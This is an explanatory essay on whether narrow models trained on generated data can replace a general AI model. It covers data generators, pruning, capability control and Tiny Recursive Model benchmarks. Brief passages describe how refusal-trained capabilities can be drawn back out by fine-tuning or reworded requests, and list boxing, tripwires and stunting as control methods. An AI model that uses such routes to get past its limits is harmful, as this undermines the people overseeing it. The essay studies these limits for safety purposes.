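# Replacing a general AI model with many narrow models trained on generated data, and what this means for capability control

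## The proposal and the terms it uses

A general model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, is an AI model that learns from broad data and can attempt most tasks a user describes in language. A specialist is a model that does one task, or one narrow family of tasks, such as reading the total off an invoice. Companies often use a general model for routine work that a specialist could in principle do, because one existing model serves many purposes.

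The proposal is to fix the list of tasks in advance and replace the general model with a set of small models, one for each task. A program or a larger model generates inputs with their correct outputs for each task, and a small model learns from those pairs. This is meant to save money and improve safety, since a model trained only on invoices should contain no information about pathogens or computer intrusion. Whether it does depends heavily on how its developers made it.

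Suppose an insurance company uses a general model for twenty recurring text and data tasks. An employee has written an instruction for each task, and the company's software sends it to the model with every new letter, email or record. One task is to sort incoming email by department. Another is to extract the policy number, accident date and sum claimed from a claim letter. Others are to standardize addresses, flag invoices that look like duplicates, and summarize phone calls in two sentences. The company is now considering using twenty small models instead, one for each task. For the claim letters, a programmer would write a script that generates thousands of differently worded letters, each containing a randomly chosen policy number, date and sum. Since the script chose these values, it can store them with the letter as the correct answer, and nobody has to label real letters by hand.

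The case for switching rests on four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

1. Each specialist does its task as well as the general model does.
2. Together the specialists cover the task set, meaning the fixed list of tasks that the company needs done.
3. The specialists cost less, counting the work of building and maintaining twenty models as well as running them.
4. The specialists' behaviour is easier to limit and to check.

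Evidence on single tasks is the easiest to find, and some of it is encouraging. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), a model from Meta's LLaMA family wrote synthetic examples for three kinds of text classification: sentiment, topic and the intent behind a message. Using these examples, smaller models from the Gemma and Qwen families beat the LLaMA model at the same tasks in 14 of 18 comparisons. But classification is an easy case because the model only has to pick from a short list of labels, so these results are weak evidence about the phone-call summaries.

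Twenty good specialists could still fail to cover the task set. A router, the component that decides which specialist receives an input, has to recognise each task correctly. A letter may also arrive in Portuguese or contain two claims, when the script generated only English letters with one claim each. The company could keep the general model as a fallback for such letters, but then it has not replaced that model, and it gives up some of the savings and control.

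A specialist's smaller size doesn't necessarily make it cheaper for the insurance company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The developer spreads that cost over all its customers, so the company pays only a fee for use, but it would bear the whole cost of building a specialist. If a task comes up only forty times a month, the specialist may never save enough to cover the programmer's time.

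The argument for narrow models is fairly strong when it comes to testing. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the developers of a task-specific system know what goes in and what should come out. They can hold back some examples from training, run the system on them and count the errors, and another evaluator with the same data can repeat the count. A general model has no single task to measure, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, and those scores are often only weakly linked to performance on a real job. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, add that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities and internal workings that are easier to understand. They also cite Eric Drexler's idea of an ecosystem of narrow AI services as a way to keep people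 in control. They give reasons for these benefits but present them as hopes. Narrow AI can still pose risks, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as potentially "highly relevant from a risk and safety perspective".

### Terms from machine learning

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and most of them are weights on the connections between layers. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs come close to the correct ones. Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a model with 1.3 billion parameters, small by current standards, that outperformed models ten times its size after training on clean, textbook-like synthetic data. That model came from the line of work behind Microsoft's Phi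 series.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage in making a general model. Developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, using a task that needs no human labels, such as filling in missing words. To do this well across many kinds of text, the model has to build internal representations that are also useful for many other tasks. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a much smaller dataset. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general image model on radiological scans.

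An adapter is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power. Training leaves the pretrained weights fixed and adjusts only a small set of added ones. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin tables to a large table of weights. If the large table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. Two thin tables of width 8 together hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many.

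The generator is whatever produces the training inputs and their correct outputs. It can be a script, like the insurance company's, or a language model with suitable instructions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly wrote questions and answers about a set of articles, with some randomness, until it had produced 28 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Training on this text sharply improved another model's accuracy on a fixed set of reading questions.

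The training distribution describes how often each possible input appears in the training data. When a generator produces all the data, this is called the generator distribution. For example, if a script writes ten formal letters for every informal one, and none in Portuguese, a Portuguese letter lies outside its generator distribution. Training reduces the average error on letters the script writes, but the company using the model cares about the average error on letters customers write. These two averages can differ a lot. *Continually self-improving AI* cites earlier work on question answering in which fine-tuned models did well on questions like those in their training data and worse on others.

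Distillation trains a small student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. In its original form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, not just its final answer. Given a handwritten 4, a teacher might assign 90 percent to "4" and 8 percent to "9", and the 8 percent helps the student learn which digits look alike. The term is now also used more loosely for training the student on text the teacher writes, which makes the teacher the generator as well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

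Pruning deletes parts of a trained network, such as individual neurons, to make it smaller. A developer might prune a general language model down to the parts that matter most for writing Python code.

### Three ways to make a specialist

A developer can train a specialist model from scratch, adapt a small pretrained model, or cut down a large one. The three methods could produce models that process claim letters equally well but differ in what else their weights contain. A test on claim letters would not reveal that difference.

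Training from scratch means starting with random weights and using only examples of the task, so everything the model knows comes from those examples. If a simple script generated them, a person can read the script to see roughly what the model could have learned. This is harder when a large teacher model generated them, because its text may contain more than the task requires. Some narrow systems clearly don't need broad data. Michaud and colleagues note that self-driving cars, for example, don't have to be trained on a huge body of text.

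Adapting a small pretrained model is the more common route for language tasks, and Program-as-Weights builds its specialists this way. The adapted model still contains what it learned in pretraining, plus the new skill. If the skill was added with an adapter, removing the adapter restores the original model. Wang and colleagues therefore still count a fine-tuned general model as general-purpose, even when it only makes one kind of prediction. They quote the European Union's AI Act, which defines a general-purpose model partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and brief fine-tuning on a narrow task such as processing invoices doesn't obviously remove that capability.

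Cutting down a large model means pruning it and then training what remains on the narrow task to repair the damage. Michaud and colleagues estimated each neuron's importance to the task from how much the error changed when they removed it, and deleted the least important neurons first. They compared this method with distillation and with training from scratch on two tasks: recognising even handwritten digits with at least 97 percent accuracy, and predicting the next token in Python files, for which they pruned a Llama model with about a billion parameters. On both tasks, pruning gave a better trade-off between the size of the specialist and the amount of training data. They call the Python result tentative, and the comparison counts only the new data, not the enormous amount already used to train the Llama model. That is probably the right way to count for a company that can download the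 Llama model for free.

This result is less encouraging for control, because pruning may leave unwanted skills behind. Michaud and colleagues also trained small networks on two separate groups of puzzles about strings of zeros and ones, then pruned each network to keep only one group. Even when they pruned as far as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back some of the unwanted one, though how much varied between networks. When they added a round of training before pruning, with a penalty that pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero, the unwanted skill did not return in these networks at any level of pruning. In the Llama model, deleting neurons at random worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting the ones that seemed least important for Python. They therefore found no sign of a separate block of "Python neurons" that a developer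 could keep while deleting the rest. They did not test what else their pruned digit and Python models could still do, although that would be the most useful thing to know here.

### Capability control, removal and suppression

Capability control means limiting what an AI system can do, as distinct from shaping what it is inclined to do. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, define it more strictly as inhibiting or erasing specific capacities so that nobody can draw them out, whether by ordinary use or by deliberate attack. Alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values, depends on context because an answer that is fine in a chemistry lesson may be dangerous elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. A capability limit applies regardless of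 context, so detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal would be out of bounds whoever asked and for whatever reason. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that hard limits are worth having because alignment can fail, even though a perfectly aligned model would not need them. This seems right, though they concede that existing methods fall short of absolute limits.

The term "capability control" also has an older, broader meaning. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided methods for controlling a very powerful AI into capability control and motivation selection, and EA Forum's *Capability control method* keeps the same division. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists the main capability control methods. Boxing cuts the AI off from the outside world, incentives reward it for cooperating, and tripwires shut it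 down if it crosses a set limit. Stunting, which limits the AI's abilities or its information, is the most similar to narrow training. Bostrom worried that an AI stunted enough to be safe might not be useful, and that a strong AI could infer a great deal from very little information. The second worry applies much less to a small model that only reads claim letters.

Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it. A suppressed capability is still in the weights, but the model does not normally show it, whereas a removed one is absent from the weights. Most chatbots that refuse to explain how to make a weapon are examples of suppression, because their developers trained them to refuse, and further fine-tuning or a cleverly worded request can bring the knowledge out again. Methods that change the training data, or that train a model to "unlearn" a topic, are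 meant to remove the capability, but unlearning often seems to leave traces from which it can re-emerge.

Siddiqui and colleagues sort the methods of capability control into three layers: the training data, the learning process and the surrounding system. The insurance company's plan could involve all three. Training from scratch on generated letters is control through data. Developers who filter a general model's training data have to find nearly every harmful example in an enormous collection, and a single missed cluster may be enough to teach the capability. A script that generates only letters avoids that search. An adapter works through the learning process, and it may control capability even less than suppression does, since training a model to read letters doesn't teach it to refuse anything else. A router that rejects everything except claim letters is control through the system.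 It can work well on the company's own servers, but anyone who obtains the model files can run them without the router.

The distinction is hard to apply from the outside, because a model that fails to show a capability in a test may still have it. Siddiqui and colleagues regard designing a test that could certify absence as an open problem. For a specialist trained from scratch, the record of its training data provides further evidence that does not depend on finding the right question to ask the model. For a specialist built from a pretrained model, such a record is available only if the original developers kept one and are willing to share it, and it may run to trillions of words.

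## How bounded training data are generated

A generator for a narrow task makes an input, finds the correct output, checks the pair and stores it, then repeats this many thousands of times. Its operators also have to remove near-copies and decide how hard the examples should be. Most published generators produce puzzles or mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers, but the insurance company's script for claim letters would follow the same steps.

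### The steps of a generator

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a puzzle about finding the route across a square grid of numbers with the lowest total. A program fills the grid with random digits from 1 to 9. The player starts at the top left, moves only right or down, and adds up the numbers in the cells on the way to the bottom right. In one sample the rows are 2 7 3 1, 5 1 8 4, 3 6 2 9 and 1 4 7 2, which allows 20 different routes. To find the answer, the program goes through the cells in order and records the lowest total for reaching each one, which is the cell's own number plus the lower of the totals recorded above it and to its left. The total for the last cell is 24, from the route straight down the left edge and along the bottom. The program then puts the grid into a fixed question text. Each new set of random digits gives another example, and a larger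 grid makes the puzzle harder.

Sampling the inputs can take more care than this. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, needed random formulas to train a network to integrate functions. A formula has the structure of a tree: in 2 + 3 × (5 + 2), the first plus sign joins the number 2 to a branch containing the rest. The obvious ways of growing trees at random favour deep ones over broad ones, or trees that lean to one side, so the training data would contain few formulas of other shapes. Lample and Charton therefore designed a sampling method that makes all shapes of the same size equally likely. Someone generating claim letters must similarly decide how often to mention a second vehicle or leave out the policy number, and the best guide is how often each happens in real letters.

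Checks catch pairs that are broken or impossible. For example, Lample and Charton's program discards formulas that contain log(0). A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the puzzle programs used by He and colleagues, so they had more to check. They asked it for eight programs on each of about 100 keywords, then had the same model judge the code and look for questions that were incomplete or had loopholes. They sent programs that failed back for revision. Finally, they dropped any program whose puzzles did not get reliably harder as its difficulty setting rose. Roughly half of the programs, 418, remained.

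Exact duplicates are easy to remove once equivalent inputs have the same form. Lample and Charton simplify their formulas first, so that 2 + x + 3 and 3 + 2 + x both become x + 5. Near-copies still remain. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) criticises integration datasets because many test formulas closely resemble training formulas, and cites an analysis that replaces every coefficient with the same placeholder, which makes 3x² + 5 and 7x² + 2 identical. A good score on such a test may only show that the network can handle formulas almost identical to those it was trained on.

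Difficulty matters because a model learns little from problems it always solves or never solves. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan et al., 2025) caps each puzzle's difficulty at the hardest setting that DeepSeek R1 or o3-mini, both strong reasoning models at the time, could solve within ten attempts. The minimum is a setting at which ordinary chat models succeeded no more than half the time. Even with easier versions of the puzzles, a model with 7 billion parameters made no progress on eight of the 35 types, and the researchers removed those types from its training data. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison et al., 2025) adjusts difficulty during training. Once a model gets 90 percent of the hardest current problems right, the program adds a harder level, and it eventually drops the easiest levels.

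### Three sources of correct outputs

The answers to the grid puzzle come from a solver, a program that works out the solution. Solvers and simple rules take little compute and give consistent answers, but they limit the data to problems they can handle. When Lample and Charton sampled random functions and had a computer algebra system integrate them, they had to discard every function the system failed to integrate.

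Working backwards from the answer avoids this. To make an integration problem, a program picks a random function, such as x² sin x, and differentiates it, which gives 2x sin x + x² cos x. Differentiation follows fixed rules and always succeeds, so the program has both a function to integrate and its answer, the original function. The insurance company's script also works backwards when it picks a date and a sum before writing a letter that includes them.

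A problem made in this way may reveal its answer. *Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) gives the example of finding a polynomial's roots, the values at which it equals zero. If the program starts from the roots 3, 5 and 7 and writes 2(X² + 1)(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7), a network can read the roots off the brackets. The program has to multiply out the brackets so that the network has a real problem to solve. Similarly, if every generated letter puts the claimed sum after the word "total", a model may learn only to look for that word.

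Backward generation also skews the mix of problems. In Lample and Charton's backward data, the function to integrate averaged 70 tokens and its integral 21, whereas the data from the solver averaged 19 and 50. With 50 guesses per problem, a network trained on backward data solved 99.7 percent of new backward problems but only 27.5 percent of the solver's, and a network trained on the solver's data solved only 17.2 percent of the backward ones. Training on both kinds, plus a third set made with the rule for integration by parts, brought the scores to 94.3 percent on the solver's problems and 99.7 percent on the backward ones. Even if every generated example is correct, a model trained on them can fail on inputs from the same task that the generator rarely produces.

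The remaining source is a teacher model, which can label or write ordinary language without a programmer having to define the answer. Its answers may be wrong, and He and colleagues tried to measure how much such errors matter by training a model on puzzles in three ways: with code that checked its answers, with reference answers that code had computed, and with reference answers that the teacher had reasoned out in words. On Big-Bench Hard, a benchmark of 23 reasoning tasks, the model's score rose from 65.9 percent to 75.2 with the checking code, 74.9 with the computed answers and 68.8 with the teacher's answers. On a harder version of the benchmark, the three scores were within half a point of each other.

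Teacher models also tend to produce repetitive data. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, each request gave the teacher ten real examples, and the teacher then reviewed its own output. A small number of generated examples was about as useful as the same number of human-labelled ones, but adding more soon helped much less than adding human-labelled ones, because the generated texts were less varied and informative. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that developers can often delete much of a synthetic dataset with almost no loss of performance. The paper's method generates data in rounds. Before each round, it picks the examples on which the student is least certain, and the teacher writes new ones like them. With the same number of examples, this worked better than generating everything in advance.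 Selecting examples by having a large model grade them was more expensive and no more effective.

### Why not run the solver?

If a program can produce the correct output for every input, the company can usually run that program instead of a network. Zeng and colleagues accept this for their own puzzles, since a sorting program is faster and more reliable for anyone who just wants a sorted list. They make models sort by hand because the practice may improve their general reasoning, much as pupils learn to multiply without a calculator. That reason doesn't apply to a company building a specialist model, which only wants one task done. If a lookup table correctly standardizes every address the generator produces, and real addresses look like the generated ones, the table is the better product.

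A network can still be worth training when it is much faster than the program, when problems are easy to construct from their answers but hard to solve, or when real inputs are messier than the program can handle.

Alfarano and colleagues trained networks to find Lyapunov functions faster than standard software can. These are formulas that prove that a changing system, such as a pendulum with friction, will stay near its resting point if it starts there. Standard software can find them for some small systems. On random systems of two to five equations, it took 935 seconds on average, with a cutoff at 2,400, while a network took 2.6 seconds, including the time to check its answer. The check is essential because the network's answer is only a guess. A network trained only on examples that this kind of software had solved also succeeded more often than the software, finding functions for 11.7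 percent of random systems with two or three equations, against 1.1 percent. Office tasks rarely offer such a gain in speed, since a rule for reading an invoice number runs faster than any network.

Integration is the best-known example of a problem that is easier to pose than to solve. On 500 backward-generated problems, Lample and Charton's network got 98.4 percent right with its first answer. Mathematica got 84.0 percent with a limit of 30 seconds per problem, Maple 67.4 and Matlab 65.2. But these problems came from the same generator as the network's training data, and a backward-trained network scored 27.5 percent on problems generated with the solver, which suggests that the comparison overstated the network's advantage.

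The evidence from Lyapunov functions is stronger, because Alfarano and colleagues also tested their backward-trained network on systems they had sampled at random and solved with software. The network found a valid function for 73 percent of them. On a second test, which required a slightly weaker kind of function, it scored 35 percent, but adding 300 examples of that kind to the million in its training data raised the score to 89 percent. A related network found functions for 12.7 percent of a set of random non-polynomial systems. No general method exists for such systems, so the solver could not have been used instead.

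The claim letters are an example of messy inputs. A pattern-matching rule can find the accident date in every letter the script writes, because the script uses only a few date formats. In real letters, it will miss "the Tuesday after Easter", or a date that a scanner has turned into "l2 March". A rule for marking benchmark answers had the same weakness, as He and colleagues found. It looked for set phrases such as "So the answer is X" and missed correct answers that were worded slightly differently. After they gave the model clearer instructions and made the rule more tolerant, the model's score rose from 62.7 to 70.4 percent. They didn't need a network for that, and a company should probably also try a better rule before training one.

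Rules are harder to write for sorting people's requests to a virtual assistant by intent. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, small models outperformed their teacher on this task after learning from as few as ten generated examples. The teacher was a language model rather than a hand-written rule, so this result supports the case for a network only indirectly. A script can also add mess deliberately, for example by recording the correct date and then misspelling the month, which trains the model to handle the kinds of mess the programmer thought of.

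### What a template covers

Suppose the script contains a single template: "My name is NAME. On DATE my VEHICLE was damaged in TOWN, and I am claiming SUM." With twenty values for each of the five slots, the script can write 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different letters, all with the same sentence structure. A sixth slot with twenty values would raise the count to 64 million, but the letters would still share one structure.

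The model has little to learn from most of these letters. After 200 random ones, the chance that a particular town has not appeared is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, and the chance that any of the hundred slot values is missing is below 0.4 percent. Every later letter only recombines values that have already appeared. Removing exact duplicates barely helps, since 10,000 random letters contain only about 16 identical pairs. But if the programmer first replaces every slot value with a placeholder, as in the test for near-copies among formulas, removing duplicates leaves a single letter. Splitting these letters into a training set and a test set would hide the problem, because both sets would have the same structure.

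Formulas can vary far more. A formula with 15 operators that each join two parts, such as plus and times, can have any of 9,694,845 tree shapes, before counting the choice of operators and numbers. The puzzle generators in *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) have separate settings for different kinds of variety. Stylistic settings change names and number formats, structural settings change features such as the type of constraint, and difficulty settings change the size of the problem. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes generating more cases under one set of rules from generating new sets of rules. For claim letters, structural variety would mean changing the order of the facts, splitting one fact across two sentences, or including a sum that the customer is not claiming.

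Even a varied generator needs a correct output to store, and for some of the company's tasks a program can't check whether an output is correct. A program can confirm that a phone-call summary has two sentences and mentions the policy number, but it can't easily check whether the summary left out the caller's threat to cancel. Published collections mostly avoid such tasks. He and colleagues, for example, removed topics unsuitable for rule-based checking. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), which describes nearly a thousand families of logic puzzles, warns that even logical correctness is often hard to check automatically. Success with generated puzzles is therefore poor evidence that training on generated summaries would work.

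A rule can also be easy to check and still miss what users mean. Suppose a programmer labels two invoices as duplicates whenever the supplier and the amount match. Monthly rent invoices would then count as duplicates of one another. A specialist could learn this rule perfectly and make no errors on a test from the same generator, but still wrongly flag rent invoices for the accountants. The company would discover the mistake only by comparing the specialist's output with its accountants' judgments on real invoices.

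### More types or more examples

Several groups have built large collections of puzzle generators. Reasoning Gym has over 100 types of task, SynLogic has 35, the collection by Zeng and colleagues has 400, and ReSyn has 418. Language models wrote the ReSyn generators, and people wrote nearly all the others. The collections are used mainly to improve general reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

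He and colleagues tested whether it is better to add more types of puzzle or more examples of each type. They trained one model on each of three mixtures, all with about 16,000 puzzles in total but with different numbers of types. Before this training, the model scored 65.9 percent on Big-Bench Hard.

| Puzzle types | Examples of each | Score after training (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 640 | 71.2 |
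| 100 | 160 | 69.9 |
| 400 | 40 | 75.2 |

The widest mixture did best, but the model with 100 types did slightly worse than the one with 25, so chance may account for part of the differences. He and colleagues report that their model beat the SynLogic model's score of 66.5. That comparison is less informative, because the SynLogic model started from a version not yet trained to follow instructions.

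Other results are mixed. Zeng and colleagues found that adding types consistently improved performance on 50 types they had kept out of training. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on 20,000 programming problems of four kinds led to better results on mathematics tests than training on 20,000 of one kind. But *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) reports almost no gain from going far beyond 50 types. With 50 types, a small Qwen model's average score rose from 49.2 to 50.2, and with 300 it reached only 50.4. Joining puzzles from the original 50 types into longer, compound ones gave 50.8. This suggests that a new type helps if it requires something new of the model, and that increasing the number of types does little by itself.

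None of these experiments involved a specialist, since they all measured reasoning across many tasks. Extrapolating from them to the claim letters is fairly safe, though, and suggests that 10,000 examples would be more useful spread over 200 sentence plans, with 50 letters each, than all written from one plan.

Training a model on one kind of puzzle can also improve it at others. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters only on algorithmic puzzles, its accuracy in algebra rose from 23.8 to 52.9 percent. Training on algebra, however, lowered its accuracy on a set of visual patterns from 6.5 to 4.2 percent. Some of the gains may come from learning to present answers in the right format. Still, the gains show that the tasks in a generator don't fully determine what a pretrained model gets better at, which complicates capability control.

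### Training repeatedly on model output

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when each new model is trained on text from earlier models. Siddiqui and colleagues connect it with poor conditioning of the generator. If the generator's instructions and seed examples are too weak, it mostly repeats a few typical outputs, and models trained on those outputs become narrower.

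A simplified calculation shows how rare cases disappear. Suppose one in 1,000 real claim letters involves a boat, and a first model generates boat letters at exactly the same rate. It writes 1,000 letters, and a second model learns only from them. The chance that none of the letters involves a boat is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In that case, the second model learns nothing about boat claims, and neither does a third model trained on its letters. With 10,000 letters, the risk in a single round falls to about 0.005 percent. Real models may lose rare cases faster because developers often set them to favour likely outputs, which lowers the expected share of boat letters.

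The harm depends on a loop in which each model's output replaces the earlier data. The insurance company's script doesn't create this loop, because code produces the letters and labels no matter how often the company retrains the model. Training a student once on a teacher's output doesn't create a loop either, although the student can inherit the teacher's gaps. If the company does train repeatedly on model-generated letters, it can keep the real letters in the training set each time. The boat claims then stay in the data, though they may become a smaller share of it.

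Training a model on its own output can improve it if the answers are reliably checked. Alfarano and colleagues ran their network on random systems, kept only the answers that passed verification, and added 1,000 of them to its million training examples. After further training, its success rate on new random systems of two or three equations rose from 11.7 to 13.5 percent, and its scores on two other tests hardly changed. When they added 5,000 such examples instead, the success rate was again 13.5 percent, but the other two scores fell from 93 to 85 percent and from 84 to 72. Every added answer had passed verification, so the drop probably came from the choice of problems, since the network could only contribute examples of the kind it could already solve.

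## Small models trained from scratch on generated data

For some tasks, a small network trained from scratch on a modest set of examples is enough. The best-known recent case is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI lab in Montreal published in October 2025. It has about 7 million parameters and solved most of a set of very hard Sudokus on which much larger general models of the time scored zero.

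### How the Tiny Recursive Model works

The model is a simplified version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 27-million-parameter model from the Singapore company Sapient. Sapient's model consists of two networks that run at different speeds, a design the company justified by analogy with the brain. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) drops the analogy and replaces the two networks with a single two-layer network.

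The network works with the puzzle, its current answer and a hidden state, which is a set of numbers that stores intermediate results. In each cycle, it updates the hidden state six times, each time using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous hidden state, and then uses the hidden state to update the answer. Three cycles make up one round, and the network goes through up to 16 rounds. Every update uses the same two layers, so one round has the depth of a network with 3 cycles × 7 updates × 2 layers = 42 layers, and 16 rounds have the depth of one with 672, without adding parameters.

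During training, a program compares the network's answer with the correct one after every round and adjusts the weights, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it has reached so far. A separate output estimates whether the answer is already correct, and if so, training moves on to another puzzle.

Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles. A program made 1,000 reshuffled copies of each training puzzle, for example by swapping all the 3s and 7s. Each copy is a valid new puzzle with a known solution. The task in Maze-Hard is to find the shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze, and it also has 1,000 training examples. ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 consist of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from two or three solved examples and apply to a new grid.

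Jolicoeur-Martineau tested two variants. One uses attention, a mechanism in which the cells' content determines which of them are combined. The other combines every cell with every other using a fixed table of weights.

| Benchmark | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny Recursive Model with attention | Tiny Recursive Model without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0 | 74.7 | 87.4 |
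| Maze-Hard | 74.5 | 85.3 | 0.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 29.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 2.4 |

All scores are percentages. The variant that does best on Sudoku solves no mazes, probably because a fixed table suits Sudoku's 81 cells but needs far too many weights for a maze's 900. A company that builds twenty specialists therefore can't assume one design will work for all of them.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed one feature at a time to see which mattered for Sudoku. Using two separate networks lowered the score from 87.4 to 82.4 percent. Using four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions to keep the total computation similar, lowered it to 79.5. The largest drop, to 56.5, came from basing each weight adjustment on only the last step of a cycle instead of the whole cycle. Larger networks don't usually do worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a larger network memorises the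 1,000 puzzles instead of learning how to solve Sudoku, but has no theory to support this. A conventional network with 27 million parameters, which produces its answer in a single pass, solved none of the puzzles.

The 87.4 percent figure may be a little high, since it comes from one training run. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo et al., 2026) repeated the training three times with the official code and averaged 83.6 percent. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller et al., 2026) tested a public reproduction, which scored 79.5 percent.

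The maze scores have a different problem. A typical maze in the benchmark has millions of equally short paths, but the original scoring accepts only the one in the answer file. When Davis and colleagues trained the Tiny Recursive Model themselves and accepted any shortest path, it reached 91.9 percent. They picked the best version by its test score, which inflates the result somewhat.

### Can it solve new puzzles?

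The network's score of 44.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 is doubtful evidence that it can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, because of how it receives the puzzles.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, investigated the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model receives the grid it has to solve and a label identifying the puzzle, but not the puzzle's worked examples. It must have learned during training which rule goes with each label, so its developers had to train it on the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles as well. The training data covered 960 puzzles: 400 from the official training set, 160 from a related collection and the 400 on which the developers then evaluated the model.

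ARC Prize doesn't regard this as a leak, because the test grids and their solutions stayed out of the training data. But when ARC Prize trained the model on the 400 evaluation puzzles alone, it still scored 31 percent, compared with 41 percent when it trained on the full training set. Most of the model's score therefore came from practice on the same puzzles it faced in the evaluation, and little from general experience with other puzzles.

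The Tiny Recursive Model uses identifiers in the same way. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) varied how they ran a trained version published by ARC Prize. The standard procedure gives the network 1,000 rotated, mirrored or recoloured variants of each test grid, converts the answers back, and picks the most common one. This got 40 percent of the puzzles right on the first attempt. With a single run on the original grid, the score fell to 29.25 percent. When they kept the voting but replaced each identifier with a blank or random one, the score fell to zero.

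Roye-Azar and colleagues write that the evaluation identifiers did not appear in the training data, but this conflicts with ARC Prize's account of the earlier model and is hard to reconcile with their own result. An identifier absent from training would have arbitrary numbers attached to it, so the network could not use it to find the right rule. Jolicoeur-Martineau's data list of 800 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 160 related ones also adds up to the same 960. The network most likely trained on the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not on their test grids.

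Such a network needs more training before it can attempt a new puzzle. *How to Train Your HRM* explains that this is because every task involves an entirely new transformation. ARC Prize trained and tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on 100 hidden puzzles in a run of more than nine hours, and the model scored 32 percent. On hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it scored 2 percent. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), a version of the Tiny Recursive Model that had scored 10 percent on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored 6.67 percent after fine-tuning on unseen ones. ARC Prize notes that all the important task-specific training in these models takes place at test time.

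None of this is a serious objection to using such networks for a fixed set of tasks. The insurance company knows its twenty tasks in advance and can train on each of them. But if it adds another task, it needs new training data and another training run, whereas a general model may only need a new instruction.

The experiments also cast doubt on whether the network solves ARC puzzles through long chains of internal steps. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that it got 38.25 percent right after one step and about 40.5 percent after all of them. In ARC Prize's tests, training the Hierarchical Reasoning Model with many rounds of refinement improved its score by more than 15 percentage points, even when it used only one round to answer. An ordinary network of the same size, trained the same way, scored within about five points of it. On ARC puzzles, repetition seems to help mainly during training.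 Repetition while answering helps more on Sudoku, where Baek and colleagues raised the Tiny Recursive Model's score from 83.6 to 92.1 percent by running it for 320 rounds instead of 16.

### Adding chance and search

The Tiny Recursive Model always gives the same answer to the same puzzle, so running it again doesn't help if its first steps lead in a wrong direction. Baek and colleagues changed this by adding a small random shift to the hidden state, with a size and direction that the network learns. Each run can then take a different course, and a majority vote picks the final answer. On Sudoku-Extreme, their network scored 86.6 percent with one run and 96.1 percent with 20. The 20 runs need about as much computation as 320 rounds of the Tiny Recursive Model, but because they run in parallel, they finish in 184 milliseconds instead of 2,755. With a single run on each variant of a grid, the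 network reached 50.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 9.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

Randomness helps most when a problem has several correct answers. In one of Baek and colleagues' tests, the network receives a chessboard with a few queens and has to add more until there are eight, none attacking another. Often several arrangements are correct, and the training data include them all, so a network that can give only one answer per board gets conflicting corrections. The Tiny Recursive Model solved 66.8 percent of these boards and 17.5 percent of a larger version with ten queens. Baek and colleagues' network, run once per board, solved 99.5 percent and 89.7 percent. This could matter for office work, since a phone call has many acceptable summaries, but summarizing a call is a very different task from placing queens.

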